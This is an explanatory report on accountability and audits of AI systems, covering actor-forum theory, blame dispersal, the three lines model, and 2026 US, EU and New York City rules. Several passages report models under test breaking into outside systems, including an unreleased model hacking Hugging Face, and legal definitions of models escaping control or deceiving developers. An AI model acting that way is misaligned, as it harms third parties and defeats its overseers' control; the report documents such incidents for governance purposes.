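# Accountability and governance audits of AI systems: who evaluates deployed models, who signs them off, and who answers for the results

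## What it means to answer for an AI system

Accountability and governance audits of AI systems examine who tests the systems, who approves them for use, and who has to explain the results. The systems range from large language models, which generate text and underlie chatbots and software agents, to narrow tools that score loan applicants or read X-rays. Often one company trains the model, another builds a product on it, and a hospital, bank or government office uses that product, so each can blame the others if it harms someone.

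### Actor and forum

Much recent writing on AI takes its definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration who was studying whether European officials and agencies were accountable. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be one person, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body such as a court, a parliament or an audit office.

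In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys a triage model, software that ranks patients arriving in the emergency department by urgency. The model gives a low score to a man with an unusual kind of heart attack, who waits four hours and suffers lasting damage. The hospital is the actor, and the health inspectorate is one forum. The hospital must tell the inspectors why it bought the model, how it tested the model on its own patients, and what it told the nurses about the score. The inspectors can ask for the test records and may find that nobody tested the model. They can then fine the hospital or order it to switch the model off.

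For Bovens, accountability requires questioning by a forum and the possibility of consequences. If the hospital only publishes the model's accuracy on its website, that is transparency, which Bovens regards as a precondition of accountability but no substitute for it, because no particular forum has to examine the figures. Consulting patients before the purchase does not count either, because it contributes to a decision rather than reviewing one afterwards. The consequences need not be legal penalties, and another body may impose them. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish but still obtains redress.

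The same hospital faces several forums at once, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A court applies the law, a medical disciplinary tribunal applies professional standards, and a patients' association applies its own criteria, so they may judge the same conduct differently. The hospital can also be a forum if its contract lets it demand explanations from the supplier.

Companies frequently call themselves "accountable" as a form of praise. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a good quality in an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold an actor to account. An auditor can check for the mechanism by asking who the forum is and what it can do.

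### Responsibility, liability and the paperwork of release

Responsibility is the loosest of the terms related to accountability. It can mean a task someone has before an event, or the blame or credit someone deserves afterwards. Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished for harm, and it may fall on someone other than the person who made the decision. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes blameworthy parties who step forward to answer from liable parties who step forward to compensate. Under strict liability, a party must compensate victims even if nobody proves it did anything wrong.

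In the triage case, the manager who skipped the local test may be to blame, the hospital's director may have to face the inspectors, and the hospital as a legal body may owe damages. The hospital could pay the patient without explaining anything, so it is dangerous to treat liability as all there is to answering for an AI system. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also criticises that view.

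Three further terms describe work done before and after a release. An evaluation tests what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. At the hospital, analysts might run the model on last year's admissions. An audit compares claims, systems or practices with stated criteria and ends in a reported conclusion. An outside firm might check whether the admissions records represented the hospital's patients and whether the purchase followed the hospital's own rules. Sign-off is a recorded decision by a named person or body that a system may be released or used, based on stated evidence and subject to stated conditions. The medical director might approve the model for adults only, with a review after three months.

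### What each party can know and change

Seven kinds of party recur in these arrangements. The table gives their usual position; contracts and laws can widen or narrow it.

| Party | What it can know | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, internal test results, known weaknesses | The model, the terms of use, the decision to release |
| Product builder | The product's purpose and its own additions; about the model, mostly what the developer discloses | The interface, the thresholds, the instructions, the choice of model |
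| Deployer | Its own staff, patients or customers, and what happens to them | Whether to buy, where to use the product, when to stop |
| Human operator | The case at hand; seldom the reason for a score | One decision at a time, if there is time and authority to disagree |
| Auditor | Whatever its access agreement or the law opens to it | Its own conclusion and recommendations |
| Regulator | Filings, incident reports, records it has power to demand | Rules, permissions, penalties |
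| Affected person | The harm; often not that a model played a part | Little directly; can complain, sue or go to the press |

The people who control an AI model are often not the ones who see it in use. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, point out that developers of such models have limited information about how others will later use them. A triage nurse using a model can see the patient but has no say over the model.

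### Why blame disperses

In 1996, the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability. Most software at the time still followed rules that programmers had written by hand. Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues revisited the barriers for machine learning, in which a system learns its behaviour from data.

The best-known obstacle to accountability is the problem of many hands. Many people contribute to a computer system, and the person closest to the harm may have made none of the decisions that led to it. Machine learning involves even more people. One group chooses the data and defines the task, others select and train a model, and others monitor it in use. Any of them may start from a general-purpose model trained by a different company. If a triage model fails on rare heart attacks, the fault may lie in the records the builder chose, in the developer's original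 model, or in a hospital setting that no one had tested. Cooper and colleagues consider it difficult but technically possible to trace such a fault to its source.

Nissenbaum called the second barrier "bugs". People accept errors as a natural hazard of software, so nobody answers for them. The excuse is more plausible for machine learning, since even a good statistical model makes some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour detector that is 94 per cent accurate. Its engineers can describe a missed tumour as an expected error. If the detector later does worse than 94 per cent, they can call that a bug, even though the cause may have been negligence or a change in the patients.

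The third barrier is using the computer as a scapegoat. The engineers can say that the detector stayed within its guaranteed margin of error, but people chose that margin. Nissenbaum's last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products while disclaiming liability in their terms of service. Some suppliers also cite trade secrets when they refuse access to independent auditors.

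Cooper and colleagues do not think the barriers are inherent in software. They cite algorithmic fairness as a counterexample, since many computer scientists began building training methods that reduce discrimination rather than dismissing discriminatory outputs as bugs or as an unavoidable result of using statistics.

Bovens lists four ways in which forums have long dealt with the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the organisation itself to account, which avoids the search for individuals. It can call the person at the top to account for everyone below. It can hold any member of the group to account, which Bovens finds hard to justify except in small collegiate bodies. Or it can judge each individual by that person's own contribution, which is the fairest method but needs the most evidence. For the hospital, an inspectorate would probably start with the organisation, while a medical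 tribunal would look at what one doctor did.

#### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), doubts the assumption so far that somebody is at fault and the forum only has to find them. The paper argues that it is fair to hold people responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened. An ordinary machine's operating manual sets out how the machine will behave, which passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. The operator then answers for normal use and the manufacturer for defects. A machine that keeps learning while it works upsets this division, because its behaviour comes to depend on experience that neither of them could foresee.

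One of Matthias's examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images in places with no senior pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. When the system diagnoses cancer in a healthy patient, Matthias argues, the programmer has done everything possible and cannot justly be blamed. Requiring an expert to check each diagnosis would defeat the system's purpose. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some harms.

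Critics reply that people still chose to deploy the machine. A clinic that buys the cancer detector chooses a system that produces false alarms, even though it doesn't choose any particular one. Matthias concedes some of this in footnotes, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without properly warning of its dangers.

Matthias dismisses statistics because a known error rate is no guarantee against the next error. That is right about a single diagnosis, but the error rate is what matters to someone deciding whether to buy the system, and it is available beforehand. Matthias also assumes that we cannot do without these machines, which is more plausible for a Mars rover than for a hospital whose nurses already do triage. And many current models do not learn in use. Mökander and colleagues note that a language model no longer updates once its developer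 has fixed it. Its outputs can still surprise everyone, so Matthias's argument still supports a narrower conclusion, that there may be nobody to blame for one particular output. Even then, the hospital can still owe an account of its decision to use the model, and strict liability can still shift the cost away from the patient.

#### The moral crumple zone

Blame sometimes falls on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Elish finds this pattern in the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, after which headlines blamed operators whose control room had given them misleading readings, and in press coverage of the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009.

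The operators in both cases made mistakes, but Elish argues that the rules left little room to fault anything else. United States regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under these rules, when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be at fault.

Operators do not always become crumple zones. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses, and blame went to the software and its manufacturer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. Elish infers that operators are most exposed to blame straight after a much-publicised accident. She is interpreting a handful of cases and their mainly American press coverage, which establish that the pattern exists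 but provide little evidence of how common it is.

The triage nurse is an obvious candidate. A hospital's policy may say that the nurse makes the final decision, even though the hospital allows the nurse only a minute per patient and provides no explanation of the score. According to an essay on AIhub, operators in this position also correct errors between accidents, and this unseen work makes the system look more reliable than it is.

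### The three lines model

Organisations try to prevent such muddles by assigning risk management tasks in advance. Banks and many other companies use the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) recommends for organisations of any size in its 2020 update. The board, or another governing body, delegates the running of the organisation to management and oversees the whole. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) works out who would fill each line at an AI company, and the hospital column applies the same logic to the triage case.

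| Line | Task | At an AI developer | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Builds or uses the system and manages its risks | Research and product managers | Emergency department |
| Second | Gives expert help, monitors and challenges the first line | Risk, legal and compliance teams | Clinical safety and risk office |
| Third | Checks the other two and reports to the board | Internal audit | Internal audit |

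Internal audit here means a permanent unit that is independent of the managers it checks. The Chartered IIA's *New lines* requires someone else to independently check any first- or second-line work that internal auditors take on.

Schuett reports a 2015 survey in which 75 per cent of internal audit professionals familiar with the three lines of defence model said that their organisation followed it, but found no high-quality study showing that it reduces risk. One objection is that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it. Another is that, with several groups in charge, each may assume that another has dealt with the problem. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) therefore gives a board's audit committee the task of examining whether the model is effective. In 2022 Schuett found no sign that large technology companies or AI research laboratories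 had adopted the model itself, though the large companies oversaw risk in somewhat similar ways and all seemed to have an internal audit function.

### Three kinds of audit

An auditor examining the developer or the hospital still has to decide what to audit. Mökander and colleagues propose three kinds of audit for large language models, which differ in what the auditor examines and how much access the auditor has.

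A governance audit examines an organisation's procedures, incentives and management systems, and who holds which role. The auditor needs access to documents, facilities and staff. The full report goes to management and directors and usually stays private. A model audit examines the trained model before anyone adapts it to a particular use, including its performance, its resistance to unexpected inputs, and how easily an outsider could extract training data. It requires deep access to the model and its data, but not to the company's internal processes. An application audit examines a finished product. It first checks whether the product's purpose is lawful and fits the model's intended use, then assesses the product's effects on people before and after launch. The auditor often needs only the product's inputs and outputs and public documents. Mökander and colleagues want at least a summary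 of these results published.

The triage model shows why one kind of audit cannot replace another. A model audit might find that the underlying model handles medical language well, and an application audit at the hospital might still find that it ranks older women too low. Only a governance audit could reveal that the developer's safety team had asked for a delay and that no one had the authority to grant it. Findings should also pass both ways between the governance audit and the other two. For example, an auditor of the developer's governance ought to check whether complaints from hospitals reach the people who retrain the model.

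Mökander and colleagues apply governance audits only to developers, arguing that the builders of applications are too many and too scattered. But their definition also covers organisations that deploy AI, such as a hospital, which has roles and decisions that an auditor can examine. They leave open who should do the audits and how to make sure that the audits lead to action. An auditor can recommend changes, but the audited organisation has to make them. Bovens observed the same of public audit offices, which can expose mismanagement but usually depend on a parliament to force a remedy.

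## What laws and pledges require, and of whom

As of December 2026, most rules for developers of frontier models require them to publish documents about their own safety work, but few require anyone else to check those documents. Illinois is the first US state to require annual outside audits, starting in 2028. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors sooner, though they face no penalty if they don't. The European Union (EU) can fine a developer a share of its worldwide turnover, but it lets most providers of high-risk systems certify their own systems. New York City has enforced outside audits of hiring software since 2023, so it has the longest record of what such a mandate achieves.

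The three state laws in the table apply to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. "Large developers" are developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Regime and start date | Who must act | What they must produce | Who receives it | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, first deadlines 31 December 2026 | Six signatories | Reports by control teams and auditors | A committee of the company's own board | Promised, with no completion date | None |
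| California SB 53, 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | The public; the state's emergency office | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, 1 January 2027 | Same | Same, plus a registration | The public; the state's financial regulator | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Same | Same, plus a signed audit report | The public; the emergency agency and Attorney General | Yes, every year | $1 million, then $3 million |
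| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Providers | Signed declaration of conformity | National authorities, on request | For some biometric systems and regulated products | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, riskiest general-purpose models, August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Providers | Safety framework and model reports | The European Commission's AI Office | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
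| New York City Local Law 144, July 2023 | Employers and employment agencies | Summary of a bias audit, notice to candidates | The public and candidates | Yes, every year | $500, then up to $1,500 per violation |

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed a run of incidents in which models under test reached computer systems outside their test environments. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four such cases and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed others. The federal government already had voluntary arrangements for reviewing new models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes an executive order that invites developers to show their most cyber-capable models to national security agencies early, but gives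 the government no power to block a launch. A second voluntary framework followed in August. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy that the government kept its rules private.

On 29 September, President Trump signed the accord with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. It calls for four layers of control:

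1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the risk that the model hacks other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

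This resembles the three lines model with an external auditor added. In Mascellino's summary of the accord, the external auditor and the board committee must be independent. The internal team has no such requirement, unlike internal audit in the three lines model, so a company could apparently staff it from the department it checks.

The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House published some on 3 December, after its AI task force met the six companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

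A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, because there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. Companies are also due to hire auditors a month before the release of the standards that would supply many of the audit criteria. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, but the first auditors may assess each company against whatever standards it has written for itself.

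#### Enforcement and the case for self-regulation

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the government announced no way of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump's list of agencies that could deal with misuse of AI left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims by businesses. The Super Intelligence Force, the task force behind the deadlines, has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It has nonetheless told developers to report incidents and warned that it will not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

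Supporters see the accord as the start of a system of self-regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers it a positive step in many ways but says other questions about governing frontier AI remain open. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, writes that the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, may allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. US stockbrokers already have such a body, which writes rules and disciplines its members.

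The best argument for the accord is probably speed, since its signatories are due to have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. Rivals that make the same promise together also have less reason to fear that safety checks will put them behind. And the accord leaves room for later laws. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both called the accord a start, whereas David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility".

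Critics doubt that promises can outweigh competition. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord also does not bind companies that did not sign it, including Microsoft and Amazon.

A more basic weakness is that the auditor reports to a committee of the audited company's own board. This provides some accountability, since directors can question and even dismiss a chief executive. But none of the five dated commitments is to publish the findings or send them to a regulator. If the directors decide not to act on a bad report, people outside the company may never learn of it.

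### California and New York: published promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework describes how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, how it reduces them before release, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how its internal governance ensures that staff do all this. The law largely leaves the content to the developer, so each company decides in its own framework who approves a release, for instance.

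The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

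With each new model, a developer must publish a transparency report on its intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and report how far outside evaluators took part. They may use no outside evaluators, as long as they report that. Developers have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger. Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty.

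SB 53 is a reduced version of SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Drafts of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the law's definitions, but in the final version the Department of Technology can only make recommendations to the legislature, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

#### SB 53 in practice

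*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the reasoning behind this design. Governments may lock in bad rules if they regulate too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. It lets companies design their own precautions, since they have most of the expertise, and gives public bodies ways to verify what the companies say.

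The part of SB 53 that relies on trust is further along, but ten months after the law took effect, the Carnegie report still treated several basic choices as open, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. It recommends that California strengthen the pool of people who can evaluate models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. These reservations carry some weight because the report is sympathetic to SB 53, which it calls "a critical first step".

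Before the law took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) put the objection more bluntly, arguing that although a company must keep its own commitments, the state has no systematic way to find out whether it does. The group expected enforcement to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

An episode in September 2026 fitted that prediction. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI may have broken SB 53 when it released its Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's complaint that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on loss of control, and had not done so. The group could spot the gap because the missing documents were meant to be public. It would not have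 had that clue if OpenAI had published an assessment describing tests that its staff never ran.

The law also missed the kind of incident that later led to the White House Accord. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover OpenAI's hack of an outside system. The definition of a critical safety incident probably explains why. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, and deception counts if a model uses it to subvert its developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into another company's servers and hurts nobody can fall outside both categories. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and its vetoed predecessor, now calls the narrower approach a mistake.

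Defenders of disclosure can reply that legislators would have struggled to write a better list in 2025. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. That is a good argument against a fixed list of required tests, but it is less persuasive against audits, since an auditor can check whether a company kept its promises, whatever they are.

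#### New York's stronger regulator

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's SB 53, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. It now has the same thresholds as SB 53 and requires the same main documents. Neither law requires an outside audit. Both require developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but let them decide how much outside work to commission.

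New York is stricter in other respects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, large developers must register every two years, and a repeated violation can cost $3 million. The law firm Davis Polk reports that the state is also creating an office to administer the law inside its Department of Financial Services. That department has broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It could therefore add detail to developers' duties by regulation, while California would generally need new legislation.

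### Illinois: the first compulsory audit

Illinois went further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. OpenAI endorsed the act, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later.

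Under the text passed by the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor receives all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. The developer may impose security measures, such as making the auditor read documents on its premises or restricting note-taking.

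The auditor then reports whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law. The report must explain any material deviation, recommend improvements, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the company has designated senior people to carry out the law's requirements and given them enough authority. The assessment of internal controls is a governance audit in the sense used earlier. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

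The audit shows whether a developer kept its promises, but it provides much weaker evidence that those promises were adequate. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help build biological weapons, then releases one untested. The auditor would compare the framework with the test records, find the gap and report the developer's explanation. The Attorney General could then sue for up to $1 million. But if the developer had promised only a superficial test and run it, the auditor could report compliance.

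Companies may also struggle to find auditors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that accountants may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. The firm also notes that a federal regime could eventually replace the state's requirements. Illinois will accept compliance with federal rules or guidance that contain equivalent duties on incident reports and outside audits. The White House Accord contains no enforceable duty of either kind, so it seems unlikely to qualify as it stands.

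### Proposals in California and Congress

California may soon follow Illinois. Newsom recently signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. In November 2026 his administration recommended going much further. Under the proposals in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law.

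The standards would address the weak promise in the example above, because an auditor could then test a developer against the state's criteria as well as the developer's own. But officials would have to keep those criteria up to date, a problem that SB 53 tried to avoid.

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with a programme of evaluations and the power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news outlet Transformer in December 2026. They rely more on the government than on auditors hired by the companies:

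- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, with most of its measures starting after 18 months.

None of the proposals would override stronger state laws, so Illinois's audits could continue alongside them.

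### The European Union

#### High-risk systems

The EU's AI Act regulates many systems that the American frontier laws do not cover. A system is high-risk under the Act if it serves a listed sensitive purpose, such as screening job applicants, scoring credit or ranking emergency patients, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. The hospital's triage model from the previous section would normally be high-risk.

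Before putting such a system on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed purposes, the provider does this itself, reviewing its quality management system and technical documentation and confirming that both match how it designed and monitors the product. The quality management system must include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff.

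Some systems need an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, need one unless the provider has fully applied recognised technical standards. For medical devices and other regulated products, the requirement depends on existing product law. A triage model that counts as a medical device would therefore usually need an outside assessment, while a tool that ranks job applicants would not.

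The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which states that the system meets the Act's requirements. The declaration gives the signatory's name and function, and the provider must keep it available to national authorities for ten years. The signature identifies someone investigators can question, but the provider as an organisation takes on responsibility for compliance and normally pays any fine. None of the American regimes described here requires an equivalent signature from the developer, though in Illinois the auditor signs.

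Deployers must monitor how a high-risk system works, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, must also assess such a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it.

These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but that year the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For now, a European hospital cannot assume its supplier has completed the AI Act's assessment, although medical device law already applies.

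#### General-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out in detail how providers can meet their duties. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act by other means.

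The code is unusually specific about who does what. A signatory must allocate four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk:

- Top executives own the risks, and operational managers handle them day to day.
- At least one senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work. This person must not also run the research or product development that may create the risks.
- A board committee, or another body with a supervisory role, oversees the process.
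- A head of internal audit, or someone comparable, gives the supervisory body assurance that the process is adequate, with external help where appropriate.

Apart from the board's oversight, this is the three lines model with different names. The White House Accord addresses similar issues, but the code more clearly separates the people who monitor a risk from those who create it.

Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test their models. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives signatories little incentive to help increase their number. Signatories explain their choice in a report to the Commission's AI Office, so an official can at least question it.

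The EU code's incident reporting rules are broader than California's. Under the code, a provider must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days, whether or not anyone was hurt. A provider whose agent hacked another company could therefore have to report it in the EU but not in California.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it chooses. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The fines are much larger than the American ones. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, a 3 per cent fine is $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

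### What an audit mandate achieved in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates at least ten business days' notice before using the tool.

The central measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.30 divided by 0.50, or 0.6. US agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, though it might face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

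Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, studied whether employers complied with the law. They had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than one employer in twenty had visibly posted an audit.

The study could not establish how many of the others were breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists human decisions, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An employer without a posted audit might use no such software, might believe its recruiters make the real decisions, or might be ignoring the law, and outsiders cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance.

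Later evidence suggests that at least some of the silence came from a failure to enforce the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced it. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same 32. The auditors faced some of the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers, so their cases are only potential, but two reviews of the same companies should not differ that much.

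The department had relied mainly on complaints, and it received only two about these tools in roughly the first two years. Few people would complain about software they didn't know had rejected them, and those who tried might not have got through. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, operators failed to route 75 per cent of them correctly.

Illinois has avoided some of these problems. Few companies train models above its threshold, and coverage depends on computing operations and revenue, which are harder to dispute than a score's influence on a recruiter. Large developers must also file a statement every year, and the state will publish a list of those that have, so a missing audit should be easy to notice. A poor audit may be harder to notice. The Comptroller exposed the city's weak review by repeating it, which was possible because much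 of the evidence was on public websites. In Illinois, the developers will hold the evidence, and the law guarantees state officials only a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

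## Naming who decides on a release

The laws and pledges described so far mostly let a company choose who approves a release. Even the EU's code of practice, which assigns responsibility for monitoring risk, does not specify who must approve a model's launch. A company has to decide this itself, preferably before a launch date is at stake.

### Six roles in a release

A release needs people who propose it, evaluate the system, challenge the evidence, decide, stop the system if necessary, and hear about the decision. A hospital that wants to use a triage model might fill the roles like this:

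- The head of the emergency department proposes the release and states which patients the model will rank.
- Analysts evaluate the model on last year's admissions.
- The clinical safety office challenges the results, for instance by asking how many women with heart attacks were in the test records.
- The medical director decides.
- The senior nurse on each shift can stop the model at once, without asking the medical director.
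- The board, the nurses and the supplier hear what the medical director decided and on what conditions.

A clinic with ten staff can't assign a different person to each role. It can combine some roles, but the person who tests the model should not be the one who wants to use it. For each role, the organisation should record who holds it, who covers absences and which systems it applies to. Otherwise, there may be nobody to decide on a release while the medical director is on holiday.

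Many organisations also name a risk owner for each serious risk, who must keep it within an agreed limit and needs the staff and budget to do so. A developer's head of security might own the risk that someone steals the model, while another executive owns the risk that it helps someone build a biological weapon. The decider then weighs the residual risk, which is what remains after the owners' safeguards, against the benefits of release. A risk officer checks the owners' work, so they should not own any of the risks they check.

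More people should have the power to stop a system than to release it. An unnecessary stop usually interrupts service for hours or days, whereas releasing a dangerous model may be irreversible. Stopping can also do harm if staff have come to depend on the system, so the hospital needs a manual procedure to fall back on. Restarting should require the decider's approval.

Models need these roles before release too. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's new monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The alert will be of little use unless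 someone on duty has the authority to halt the run.

### Why one decider

Suppose five managers each approve their part of a launch. The lawyer approves the terms of use, the security chief approves the servers, and so on. After an accident, each can truthfully say that their own part was sound, although nobody decided that the whole system was safe enough. The company's own procedure has created this "problem of many hands". If one named person has to approve the whole system, a court or inspectorate knows whom to question, and that person has a reason to ask difficult questions before the release.

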